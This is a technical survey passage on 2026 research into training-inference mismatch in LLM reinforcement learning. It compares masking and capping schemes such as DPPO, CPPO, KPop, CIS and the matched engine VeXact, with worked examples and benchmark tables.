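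Capping the importance weights made training worse in these experiments, contrary to what Yao and colleagues found with truncated importance sampling (TIS). Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap mainly affects rare tokens, because their ratios vary most, and that the lost signal biases the update.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether loosening PPO's bounds for rare tokens would help. When they removed both bounds only for tokens with a sampling probability below 0.1, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned much faster. This worked better than removing either bound alone. Removing only the upper bound kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower bound sped up learning at first, but entropy then collapsed and the reward fell.

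Larger tests covered five combinations of model and training method, including a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with the clip-higher setting and scored higher on the AIME competition problems. The baselines, which included GRPO and CISPO, were often unstable. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, DPPO without expert replay outscored the baselines that used it, and adding replay improved DPPO further. DPPO also raised rewards faster than GRPO on open-ended tasks, where a second model grades the answers.

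The top-K version did no better than the binary one. According to verl's *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)*, the library implements only the binary versions because they are simple.

### A budget for the whole prefix

DPPO uses the same threshold at every position. Mao, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that an early change matters more because all the later text depends on it. Their bound on the objective's error multiplies the expected divergence at position $t$ by $T-t$, the number of tokens still to come. In a response of 10,000 tokens, a given divergence at token 100 therefore adds 99 times as much to the bound as the same divergence at token 9,900.

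Their method, CPPO, published in June 2026, gives each position a weight $w_t$ that is larger early in the response, and sets two limits:

$$w_tD_t\le\delta,\qquad \sum_{j\le t}w_jD_j\le\delta_b\sum_{j\le t}w_j$$

The first is a limit on the token itself, and the second is a budget for the average divergence up to that point. CPPO masks a token's update if the token exceeds either limit and the update would move the token's ratio further from 1.

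For example, with equal weights, a token limit of 0.2 and a budget of 0.02, the eleventh token may reach a divergence of 11 × 0.02 − 0.10 = 0.12 if the first ten average 0.01. If the first ten average 0.02, the eleventh may reach only 0.02.

In theory, the improvement in the error bound comes entirely from the budget. With the same token limit at every position and rewards of at most 1, the budget reduces the bound from $2T(T-1)\delta^2$ to $2T(T-1)\delta\delta_b$, a tenfold reduction in this example. Letting the weights fall to a minimum $w_{\min}$ multiplies the bound by $1/w_{\min}$, because late tokens can then move further. Even with equal weights, the bound is about 134,000 for a response of 4,096 tokens, which is too large to be a useful guarantee, though the analysis does give a reason to watch the prefix.

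Mao and colleagues tested CPPO on base models of several sizes. All the token-level masks used the same top-20 approximation of the TV distance, so differences in the results come from the masking rules, not the approximation. CPPO had the highest average score on three years of AIME problems at every model size, and the ablation results supported keeping both limits.

CPPO addresses the problem that Tian and colleagues found with µ-GRPO, where harmful updates came from text that followed an almost impossible token. But the budget is an average, so a long prefix dilutes a single bad token, and the budget is better suited to gradual drift. With equal weights, a divergence of 0.2 at one position raises the average over 5,000 tokens by only 0.00004. Li and colleagues' Trust Region Masking would drop the whole response because of that token, discarding much more data.

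### Predicting the effect of the next step

DPPO measures how far the whole distribution has moved, but still uses the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update would move it further. These two tests can conflict. In July, *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second test with a calculation of whether the next gradient step would increase the divergence.

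A step that reinforces the sampled token $c$ changes each logit in proportion to $\mathbf 1[v=c]-\pi(v)$. Differentiating the KL divergence from $\mu$ to $\pi$ along this step gives

$$\dot D=\big(\pi(c)-\mu(c)\big)+\sum_v\pi(v)\big(\mu(v)-\pi(v)\big)$$

The first term has the same sign as $\rho_t-1$, so PPO and DPPO use only that term. The sum accounts for the other tokens, whose probabilities must fall when the probability of $c$ rises. The new mask removes a token if $D_t>\delta$ and $A\,\dot D>0$.

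Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at sampling and now have 0.80, 0.09 and 0.11. The KL divergence is 0.18, above Zhou and colleagues' threshold of 0.15. The model sampled the third token in a successful response, and its ratio is 1.1, so DPPO would mask the token to stop its probability from rising further. But most of the probability it would gain would come from the first token, whose probability has risen too far. The derivative of the divergence is −0.13, so the update would reduce the divergence, and the predictive mask keeps it.

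Inference engines usually return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so Zhou and colleagues estimate the sum from the top 20 and the leftover probability. The two ways they tried of handling the leftover performed almost identically. With the binary KL divergence, the derivative reduces to $2(1-\pi(c))(\pi(c)-\mu(c))$, which always has the same sign as $\rho_t-1$. The new mask is then identical to DPPO's, so users of verl's binary KL version would gain nothing from it.

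The training runs used Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in two setups. Both of those setups used eight-bit arithmetic, which widens the gap between the engines, and GRPO with clip-higher collapsed in both. DPPO stayed stable in all four settings, but the predictive masks scored higher. A tighter threshold of 0.05 lowered every method's score, but the predictive masks stayed ahead.

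Direct measurements show a smaller advantage. In each of 61 trials, Zhou and colleagues generated 1,024 responses, applied one real update and checked whether the divergence at each token had grown. On average, 1,435 tokens per trial lay outside the trust region, and the two rules gave different results for only 82 of them. Among these 82, the divergence grew for 34.2% of the tokens that only the predictive rule kept and 36.9% of those that only DPPO's rule kept. The predictive rule did better in 38 of the 61 trials, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in fourteen.

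The predictive rule is also wrong about a third of the disputed tokens it keeps. It calculates the effect of one token's gradient, but the optimiser applies the gradients of the whole batch at once.

### KPop: a divergence between the engines

DPPO and its successors limit all movement away from the sampling policy. KPop, which Guo and colleagues published on 26 May 2026, deals only with disagreement between the engines when they run the same weights. It followed the runs in which IcePop masked fewer tokens while the engines drifted apart. In those runs, the training engine also assigned lower and lower probabilities to newly generated tokens, and learning became less stable and less effective.

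IcePop's mask can miss growing disagreement because its band is wide. The lower bound of 0.5 allows the log-probability to fall by up to 0.69, and the upper bound of 5 allows it to rise by up to 1.61. If the typical gap grew from 0.03 to 0.3, the average gap would be ten times as large, but those tokens would all stay inside the band.

Guo and colleagues also found that training was very sensitive to the bounds. The gap grew dramatically with a band of 0.4 to 5, which they describe as narrower, although it is wider than the standard band.

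KPop replaces the ratio test with the binary KL divergence:

1. The trainer takes the sampled token's probability $q$ from the inference engine and $p$ from the training engine, at the same weights.
2. It computes $\mathrm{KL}_B(p\,\|\,q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}_B(q\,\|\,p)$.
3. It keeps the token if the larger value is at most $\varphi$, and masks it otherwise.

In a June 2026 request to add KPop to verl, the GitHub user yan-sun-x proposed a preset of $\varphi=2$. The calibrated importance sampling (CIS) experiments described below use the same value and, as in IcePop, multiply each kept token's term by its mismatch ratio. The weights for five tokens are then:

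| Inference probability | Training probability | Larger binary KL | IcePop weight | KPop weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0014 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.999 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 2.89 | 3.96 | 0 |

At this threshold KPop keeps rare tokens, as intended, but it also keeps the token with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, a disagreement that a ratio band also misses. It mostly removes tokens that one engine is almost certain about and the other is not. The second row shows a more serious problem, which is that a token can pass with a weight of 50 when there is no separate cap. The divergence measures how much the distribution has changed, but doesn't limit how much a single token can add to the gradient's variance.

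It is unclear how much KPop contributed to Ant Group's trillion-parameter model Ring-2.6-1T. In *Ling and Ring 2.6 Technical Report*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) credit KPop with keeping the model's training stable, but inclusionAI's model card, *Ring-2.6-1T*, names IcePop.

### CIS: disagreement measured in log-odds

The September 2026 study by Yu, Zhao and colleagues, which supplied the earlier measurements of mixture-of-experts mismatch, measures disagreement differently. Let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between the log-odds that the two engines give the sampled token:

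$$\varepsilon=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The mismatch ratio $k=p/q$ is then

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

This holds because $e^\varepsilon=\frac{p(1-q)}{(1-p)q}$, so the right-hand side is $p+\frac{p(1-q)}{q}=\frac pq$. Subtracting 1 gives $k-1=(1-p)(e^\varepsilon-1)$. A given difference in log-odds therefore moves the ratio far from 1 when the token is improbable, but hardly at all when its probability is near 1.

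The two tokens at the start of the section have log-odds differences of nearly the same size, 2.30 and −2.20, although their binary KL divergences differ by a factor of about 360. Binary KL measures how much the disagreement changes the distribution, while the log-odds difference measures how unusual the disagreement would be as numerical noise.

Yu and colleagues tested the second claim on about 12 million tokens from a mixture-of-experts model loaded into both engines. The typical size of $\varepsilon$ varied by a factor of only 1.8 across confidence levels, while that of $\log k$ varied by a factor of about 320,000. A single threshold on $\varepsilon$ therefore treats similar numerical errors alike at every confidence level.

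Only large positive values of $\varepsilon$ need a limit. A negative $\varepsilon$ cannot produce a large weight, because $k$ then lies between $p$ and 1. At a trained checkpoint, the average of $e^{\varepsilon}$ was about 7, but a few extreme positive values of $\varepsilon$ raised the average of its square to 9.2 million.

CIS therefore limits $e^\varepsilon$ to $1+\lambda$. Substituting this limit into the identity gives the token's weight:

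$$f=\min\big(k,\ 1+\lambda(1-p)\big)$$

With the default $\lambda$ of 2.3, the cap is 3.30 for a token with probability 0.001, 2.15 at 0.5 and 1.23 at 0.9. The trainer uses $f$ in place of the capped ratio in TIS. CIS caps weights but never sets them to zero, so it is not strictly a mask.

CIS keeps the factor $1-p$ in the cap at or above 0.005. Without this floor, the cap would come so close to 1 as $p$ approaches 1 that rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities could be enough to exceed it. The next table compares the resulting weights.

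| Inference probability | Training probability | $\varepsilon$ | Exact ratio | TIS | IcePop | KPop | CIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2.30 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 3.30 |
| 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.99 | 4.17 | 2 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 2.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 2.51 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | −2.20 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

CIS gives more weight than TIS to the rare token and less to the confident token at 0.98. The last token, whose disagreement a fixed band misses, gets the same weight under all four methods. CIS is designed not to adjust that weight, because it matches what exact importance sampling would give.

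The proof that CIS limits variance also applies to any bounded cap. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and use measurements to show that their cap is better. CIS had a bias of 0.0064 on logit gradients from 6,000 positions, compared with 0.0078 for TIS. It also added less variance than the exact ratio (0.0081 compared with 0.0132).

### The comparison on three models

The next table extends the earlier comparison of TIS and IcePop to the other methods that Yu and colleagues tested. It again gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation across three runs. All the training problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

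| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 ± 0.22 | 35.83 ± 1.08 | 68.26 ± 0.27 |
| Exact ratio | 32.48 ± 1.21 | 35.47 ± 0.34 | 68.72 ± 0.30 |
| TIS | 31.40 ± 2.47 | 36.02 ± 0.51 | 69.14 ± 0.30 |
| KPop | 33.50 ± 1.04 | 36.22 ± 0.74 | 69.06 ± 0.29 |
| IcePop | 34.18 ± 0.55 | 36.73 ± 0.73 | 68.99 ± 0.51 |
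| Capped response ratio | 32.28 ± 0.86 | 35.95 ± 0.20 | 68.99 ± 0.61 |
| Masked response ratio | 31.15 ± 0.67 | 36.10 ± 0.71 | 68.68 ± 0.15 |
| GSPO | 28.90 ± 1.25 | 36.47 ± 0.43 | 69.23 ± 0.16 |
| FP16 | 31.02 ± 0.39 | 36.07 ± 0.61 | 68.53 ± 0.31 |
| CIS | 34.78 ± 0.25 | 37.16 ± 0.73 | 69.88 ± 0.55 |

CIS has the highest average on all three models, and its lead over no correction on the first model is large compared with the variation between runs. Its leads over IcePop, of 0.60, 0.43 and 0.89 points, are much less certain. With three runs per method, they are about 1.7, 0.7 and 2.1 standard errors. Half of the lead over IcePop on Qwen3-30B-A3B comes from Minerva, a benchmark of 272 problems, where CIS solved about six more on average. On knowledge and coding tests, CIS scored 56.79% and IcePop 56.60%, a difference that is also within the variation between runs.

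Yu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and left the baselines at their default settings. Six other positive values, from 0.45 to 9.2, gave averages between 32.5% and 34.1%, all below IcePop's 34.2%. CIS therefore leads on this model only with the best value they tried. The results on the other two models are fairer evidence for CIS, because they kept $\lambda$ fixed there.

The ablations are stronger evidence for adapting the cap than the small lead over IcePop. On Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, CIS reduced the weight of 3.8% of tokens. A fixed cap of 1.13 reduced the weight of a similar share, but the average fell to 8.88%. Both caps bring weights closer to 1, but 83% of the tokens that CIS caps have a training probability of at least 0.9, where capping removes little weight. With the fixed cap, more of the weight it removes comes from uncertain tokens. This supports Qi and colleagues'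 suspicion about why capping hurt their runs, although the three runs with the fixed cap varied widely.

The fixed-cap runs would also have looked healthy during training, with an average reward of 0.78 in the last of three passes through the data. But the final models solved only 15% of the GSM8K test problems. Although the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the test used a slightly different prompt and the models always chose the most likely token, the difference is very large.

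Another ablation raised the weights of tokens with low ratios to at least 0.5, and the average fell to 6.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that a correction should leave low ratios unchanged, but the experiment tested only raising these weights. IcePop instead sets them to zero, and most of the tokens it masked had ratios below 0.5. Its good results suggest that masking such tokens does little harm.

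#### Was the test of KPop fair?

IcePop, the simpler rule, beat KPop on two of the three models and trailed by only 0.07 points on the third. Yu and colleagues corrected an error that would have put KPop at a disadvantage, so the reimplementation doesn't seem to explain this result.

The training library, AReaL, capped probabilities at $1-10^{-8}$ to avoid dividing by zero. In 32-bit arithmetic that number rounds to 1, so the cap had no effect. If both engines gave a token a probability of exactly 1, the divergence was undefined, and if only one did, it was infinite. The library masked the token in either case and reported that KPop was masking 22% of tokens, most of which the engines agreed on perfectly. Recomputing the divergence for the same logged tokens in 64-bit arithmetic reduced the share to 0.45%. The results in the table come from the corrected version. The verl request avoids the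 error by using a cap of $1-10^{-6}$, which stays below 1 in 32-bit arithmetic.

KPop's lower scores more likely come from the weights it leaves unlimited. On Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, KPop's gradient norm peaked at 29 on average, compared with 2.8 for IcePop, 3.0 for CIS and 70 for the exact ratio. A smaller $\varphi$ or an added cap might have helped, but Yu and colleagues tested only the default.

The runs were also too short to test whether KPop solves the problem it was meant to solve. Each had 87 updates, with responses of at most 1,024 tokens, whereas Guo and colleagues were concerned with a gap that widens over a long run. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 95% of the GSM8K test problems before training, which left little room for improvement.

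The uncorrected baseline may also have included some correction. Its runs skipped the step in which the training engine recomputes the old probabilities, so PPO's ratio would have had to use the inference engine's probabilities instead. Clipping would then already have masked some tokens on which the engines disagreed. Qi and colleagues recommend using the inference engine's probabilities in the ratio for stability.

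None of the token-level corrections made the engines agree more closely. By the last pass of the runs on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, the typical largest log-ratio in a batch was 9.5 without correction, 24 with IcePop, 27 with KPop or CIS, and 38 with TIS. The corrected models had also learned more and become more certain, which may explain part of the difference. They reached higher accuracy even as the disagreement grew, so the corrections worked by limiting how much the disagreement affected the update.

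## February to May 2026: tests of whether masks cure instability or conceal it

Most of the experiments so far compare one correction with another, or with none. They can't show how the same run would have gone if the two engines had matched exactly, so a mask that outperforms other corrections may still leave much of the damage in place. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, May 2026) supplied that comparison.

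### An engine that matches the trainer

Zhong and colleagues' rollout engine, VeXact, gives every sampled token the same probability as the FSDP training engine, down to the last bit. Both engines run the same implementation of the model with the same GPU routines, so they round at the same points. These routines also add numbers in a fixed order, whatever else is in the batch. The fixed order slows computation, and the team built VeXact mainly for diagnosis.

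An example from Qwen3-8B shows the kind of disagreement VeXact removes. vLLM generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers", and the training engine gave most of these tokens nearly the same probabilities as vLLM did. Where vLLM generated "that", however, the training engine gave the highest probability, 0.56, to a colon and a line break.

In their first experiment, Zhong and colleagues trained the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on DAPO's mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024. They used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, with one update per batch and no clipping, so no mask could hide the effect of the mismatch.

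| Run | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline (step 280) | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The dense model Qwen3-1.7B was also much more stable with VeXact. Ke and colleagues had already stopped a collapse by running both engines in the same mode. The VeXact result is stronger evidence because VeXact removes the gap between the engines completely and leaves the algorithm, data and learning rate unchanged. Any two runs would differ somewhat by chance, but later GRPO experiments gave the same result with three random seeds, a second dataset and a Llama model.

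### Recomputation and bypass

GRPO needs an old probability for the denominator of its ratio, and a trainer can get it in two ways. With recomputation, the training engine evaluates the sampled tokens again before the update. With bypass, the trainer uses the probabilities that the inference engine recorded while sampling:

$$r_{\text{recomp}}=\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}},\qquad r_{\text{bypass}}=\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{infer}}}$$

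Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.10, the training engine gave it 0.12 at the same weights, and an update has since raised the training probability to 0.13. With a positive advantage and an upper clipping bound of 1.2, the token's weight depends on the method:

| Method | Ratio that the clip tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Bypass | 1.30 | 0 |
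| Recomputation with TIS | 1.08 | 1.30 |

Recomputation leaves the disagreement between the training and inference engines out of the token's weight. Bypass includes that disagreement, so the clip removes a token even though training has changed its probability by only 8%. Adding truncated importance sampling (TIS) to recomputation gives the token the correct weight, and clipping then depends only on how much training has changed its probability.

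Zhong and colleagues tested recomputation and bypass on Qwen3-1.7B, with four updates per batch. With VeXact, where the two methods are identical, training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. With vLLM and bypass, it fell to about 0.4 and went no lower.

Qi and colleagues had recommended using the inference engine's recorded probabilities for stability. The two results are compatible because Qi and colleagues' stable runs combined those probabilities with DPPO's limit on divergence, while Zhong and colleagues kept PPO's clip.

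### What the monitors missed

During the first 700 steps with recomputation, the reward was already falling, but the KL estimates stayed nearly flat and close to those of the healthy VeXact run, and the gradient norm spiked only later. The signed KL estimate was even lower than VeXact's because positive and negative terms cancelled.

The curve stayed flat because this KL estimate, like the update ratio, compares the training engine only with itself. With bypass, the same estimate includes the inference probabilities, and it rose noticeably. KL can therefore detect the problem when it includes those probabilities, but a trainer who recomputes old probabilities needs a second measure that compares the two engines directly.

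To find out what was going wrong behind the flat curve, Zhong and colleagues rewrote each unclipped token's loss as

$$C(r)=-(r-1)A$$

This has the same gradient as the usual loss but is zero when the ratio is 1. They computed it for the same tokens with both denominators. It stayed near zero with the inference engine's probabilities, but with the recomputed ones it separated by the sign of the advantage, with a larger positive shift for tokens in failed responses. When $A$ is negative, $C$ is positive only if $r$ exceeds 1, so the mismatch acted as a directional bias, with the training engine on balance giving these tokens higher probabilities when it should have been lowering them.

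They argue that bypass fails because the optimiser improves the training engine's version of the policy, while the inference engine's version writes the next responses. An update can therefore raise a token's probability in one engine without raising it in the other. They checked this in a separate experiment on grade-school problems by recalculating the probabilities of past responses after each of the first 10 updates. For 17.3% of tokens, the probability moved against the sign of the advantage. They report that with VeXact, every token's probability moved in the correct direction.

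That perfect score can't cover every token. Suppose a correct and a wrong response to the same prompt begin with the same word. The word's probability can move in only one direction, but the two responses have advantages of opposite sign, so one of the two tokens must count as misaligned. Yang and colleagues had also found that, in an ordinary update, more than half of the confident tokens with positive advantages failed to become more likely. The test may have measured how often the two engines moved in different directions. The training curves are much better evidence for the effect of the mismatch than the 17.3% figure.

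### Which corrections track the matched run

VeXact provides a reference run without mismatch, so a correction can be judged by how closely its run follows that one. Zhong and colleagues tested four corrections on Qwen3-1.7B. All four mask a whole response when its score, a sum of either K3 or K1 (the signed log-ratio), exceeds 0.001. Two also cap each token's mismatch ratio at 2, as TIS does.

| Response mask measures | Score | Token cap | Old probabilities | Result |
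|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch and policy movement together | K3 | None | Bypass | Lower reward than masking on mismatch alone |
| Mismatch alone | K3 | None | Bypass | Higher reward, but further from VeXact than with the cap |
| Mismatch alone | K3 | 2 | Recomputed | Follows VeXact closely |
| Mismatch alone | K1 | 2 | Recomputed | Almost the same |

Masking on mismatch alone probably works better than masking on mismatch and policy movement combined, because PPO's clip already limits policy movement. A mask that measures both may drop a response simply because the model has learned from it.

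Zhong and colleagues attribute the combined method's advantage to the cap handling single outlier tokens and the mask handling responses whose small gaps add up. But the combined runs also switched from bypass to recomputed probabilities, which may matter more. In their GRPO experiment, the largest log-probability gap in a batch was around 1.0, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.7 or 0.37, so a cap of 2 can have affected only a few tokens. The switch, however, changes which ratio the clip tests for every token. In the worked example above, the switch restores a token's gradient, which bypass removes. The comparison doesn't include a run with the cap but no response mask, which would help separate these effects.

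Zhong and colleagues define the score as a sum over tokens, but they took the threshold of 0.001 from earlier work, including Trust Region Masking, where it limited the average. As a limit on the sum, 0.001 would be extremely strict, since a single token with a ratio of 1.05 contributes 0.0012, enough to reject the whole response. Anyone copying the threshold should first check whether their software applies it to the sum or the average.

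The experiment shows that a correction applied after sampling can recover nearly all the stability of a matched engine, at least on one small model. Zhong and colleagues point out that such a correction still discards some useful data, and that a matched run is needed to tell how close it comes to a matched engine's stability. They tried only this pair of thresholds, so the experiment doesn't show how sensitive the result is to that choice or identify a correction that merely delays the fall.

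### Does the optimiser create the mismatch?

Evidence that masks can delay a collapse without preventing it had appeared in February. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argued that the mismatch is more than a fixed numerical error and arises from the optimisation itself. Two of them, Yingru Li and Jiacai Liu, had earlier helped to develop masks for whole responses.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with one update per batch. Validation accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the gap between the engines' log-probabilities for whole responses began to grow. The gradient norm rose too, although the useful part of the gradient should shrink as a model fits its training data. They concluded that noise made up a growing share of the gradient. When they cut the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$, the gap stayed small.

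Their argument for a smaller learning rate $\eta$ rests on a standard bound. If $b$ is the bias of the gradient estimate, $V$ its variance and $L$ a limit on how quickly the true gradient changes, the expected improvement from one step is at least

$$\eta\Big(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla J\|^2+\eta(1-L\eta)\langle\nabla J,b\rangle-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(V+\|b\|^2\big)$$

Halving a small $\eta$ roughly halves the first term, which is the real progress, and halves the middle term, which contains the direct effect of the bias. It divides the last term, the penalty for noise, by four. A lower learning rate therefore helps against noise, but if the bias opposes the true gradient and outweighs it, a lower rate only slows the model's decline.

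#### A schedule set by response length

A low learning rate from the start would waste the early, stable part of training, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a warning sign. They chose response length, which jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, well before the collapse. Their bound on gradient error, like the classical bound, grows with the square of response length.

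Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which the length jumps.

| Model | Jump in length | Interval tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 125 | Stable |
| | | 204 | Stable, slightly better |
| | | 250 | Collapse delayed |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 100 | Slightly worse than 160 |
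| | | 160 | Best |
| | | 204 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 declined |

The factor of 1.8 is based on these two models, and the interval of 204 was the length of one pass through the data. But a fixed number of passes would be a poor predictor of when training collapses, because training on only a quarter of the problems, and so repeating each one more often, collapsed somewhat later than training on all of them.

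#### Masks and caps without the schedule

Zhang and colleagues also tried token-level and response-level importance sampling at a constant learning rate, with caps and with masks. Most versions trained for longer than the uncorrected run but then collapsed more completely. Only the token-level cap, TIS, prevented collapse. A token-level mask failed on its own but was stable with the learning-rate schedule. Adding the schedule to TIS raised accuracy further and reduced the spikes in the mismatch.

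This is the clearest case here of a mask postponing a failure, but it doesn't count against every mask. This one removed all tokens with ratios above 2, and that threshold may have been the problem, because the Ling Team had found that lowering IcePop's upper bound from 5 to 2 destabilised training immediately.

#### Weighing the two explanations

Because Zhang and colleagues had no run without mismatch, their experiments show that the mismatch and the gradient noise rise together and that smaller updates restrain both, but not which causes the other. Their measure, as they define it, sums over the tokens of a response, so longer responses raise it even if the gap per token stays the same. Switching to FP16 didn't prevent the collapse, and they take this as evidence that precision isn't the root of the problem. But FP16, unlike VeXact, only narrows the gap between engines without closing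 it.

VeXact provides stronger evidence about causation because it changes only the engine. If noisy optimisation alone were enough to cause these collapses, the matched runs should have collapsed too. But both studies can be right about their own runs, since a small numerical bias may start the process and the size of the updates may determine whether it grows. The Ling Team's theorem about IcePop describes this kind of feedback, in which the step size sets how fast the gap grows. The missing test is to run VeXact on Zhang and colleagues' models at the constant learning rate. A collapse would show that the optimiser can fail without the mismatch.

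Later measurements suggest that the gap doesn't have to grow early in training. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separated disagreement at equal weights from the effect of stale weights. Disagreement at equal weights stayed near 0.02 nats per token over 40 updates with an eight-bit inference engine, while the effect of stale weights grew about a hundredfold with a stale engine. Forty updates are too few to rule out the later growth that Zhang and colleagues saw.

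### Reading the share of masked tokens

A trainer can log the share of masked tokens with little extra computation, but how to interpret it depends on the masking rule. With IcePop, the share rose as training continued on Ring-mini-2.0 but fell in the runs that led to KPop, even though the mismatch between the training and inference engines was growing. In Zhong and colleagues' GRPO runs, IcePop's band would have removed only some of the most extreme tokens, even though the uncorrected run was approaching collapse.

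The share also doesn't measure how much weight each token loses or in which direction. Yu and colleagues had already found very different accuracies with two caps that affected about 4% of tokens. When they removed the floor that keeps CIS's cap from acting on rounding errors, each affected token lost a negligible amount of weight, yet average accuracy dropped from 34.8% to 29.0%, below that of the uncorrected runs.

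#### Resetting the reference policy

Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, used the share of unmasked tokens as a control signal. They studied asynchronous training, where the inference engine keeps generating while the trainer updates the model. By the time a response arrives, the trainer may have discarded the weights that produced it, and one response may contain tokens from several versions of the model. The trainer then can't recompute the true old probabilities unless it stores old copies of the weights. Doing so took an extra 178 seconds per step for Qwen3-30B-A3B and up to 76 gigabytes of storage.

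One cheap substitute interpolates between the probability $\mu$ that the inference engine recorded and the current training probability $\pi$. Guan and colleagues show that this adds no information. If $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}=\alpha\log\mu+(1-\alpha)\log\pi$, the ratio that the mask tests is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\mu}=\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big)^{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, an upper bound of 1.01 on this ratio is the same as a bound of about 1.02 on $\pi/\mu$. The method only changes the thresholds, although it appears to separate mismatch from staleness.

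Their alternative computes the old probabilities with a moving average of recent weights. If this average lags too far behind the model, its probabilities drift away from the inference engine's and the mask removes more and more tokens. Guan and colleagues therefore track the share of tokens that survive both the mismatch mask and PPO's clip. When this share drops below 0.9, they reset the average to the current weights.

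| Weight on the past average | Reset | Tokens kept | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | Almost none by the end | Slower early than with 0.75 |
| 0.75 | None | Below 2% at the lowest point | Fastest early |
| 0.75 | Below 0.9 | High after three resets | Most of the early gain kept |
| 0.5 | None | Many more than with 0.75 | Slower early |

Here the share is a useful signal because it has a known cause and a direct remedy. On one set of simulated customer-service tasks, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 33.4% with the moving average, 18.3% with whatever recent weights were available, and 34.6% with the exact old weights. The gap was much smaller on other tasks, and these scores don't isolate the contribution of the resets.

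The threshold of 0.9 doesn't transfer to other masks. Guan and colleagues used very narrow bounds, often within 1% of a ratio of 1, so masking a tenth of the tokens was an early warning. IcePop normally masks so few tokens that by the time it masked a tenth, the engines' token probabilities would differ seriously. A sustained change from a run's normal masking rate is more informative than any fixed percentage.

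#### How much data is really left

The effective sample size is a better guide to whether importance weights are still usable. As a fraction of the batch, it is

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]}$$

when the weights $\rho$ average 1. Suppose 99 tokens in 100 have a ratio of 0.9 and one has a ratio of 10.9. The effective sample size is then only 0.50, although a mask with an upper bound of 5 would remove just 1% of the tokens. As with KL monitors, the calculation has to include the masked tokens.

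Li and colleagues found that the measure gave a timely warning in runs on stale data. With Qwen3-1.7B and capped importance sampling, it fell below one half at step 11. At the same step, the model began to differ from models trained on fresh data by more than those models differ from one another. By step 40, the model's accuracy had fallen to 0.5%, from 33.4% before training. The experiment tested staleness, so the threshold of one half may not suit numerical mismatch.

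### Calm curves and a worse model

Li and colleagues also report the clearest example here of a failure that does not show up in the usual measurements. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, while the inference engine kept the initial weights for all 40 updates. The update combined PPO's clip with score centering. In two of three runs, accuracy fell below its starting value of 33.4%, and the answers shrank to about 26 tokens.

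Yet the KL divergence from models trained on fresh data stayed as low as the divergence between two such models. Li and colleagues measured it on text written by the initial model, but training had mainly changed how the models continued text that the initial model would hardly ever write. Clipping and centering can't correct such changes, because they act only at positions in the sampled responses. Tian and colleagues found the reverse problem, in which stale data contained text that the current model would almost never produce.

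The failure was visible in responses from the trained models. Li and colleagues measured how far these responses had moved from the initial model, and how much of that change came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.001. These tokens accounted for at most 14% of the change before the collapses and about 90% when they occurred. Copying the current weights to the inference engine whenever the effective sample size fell below one half prevented the collapse in all three runs. Each run needed only one copy, and average accuracy reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for training on fresh data.

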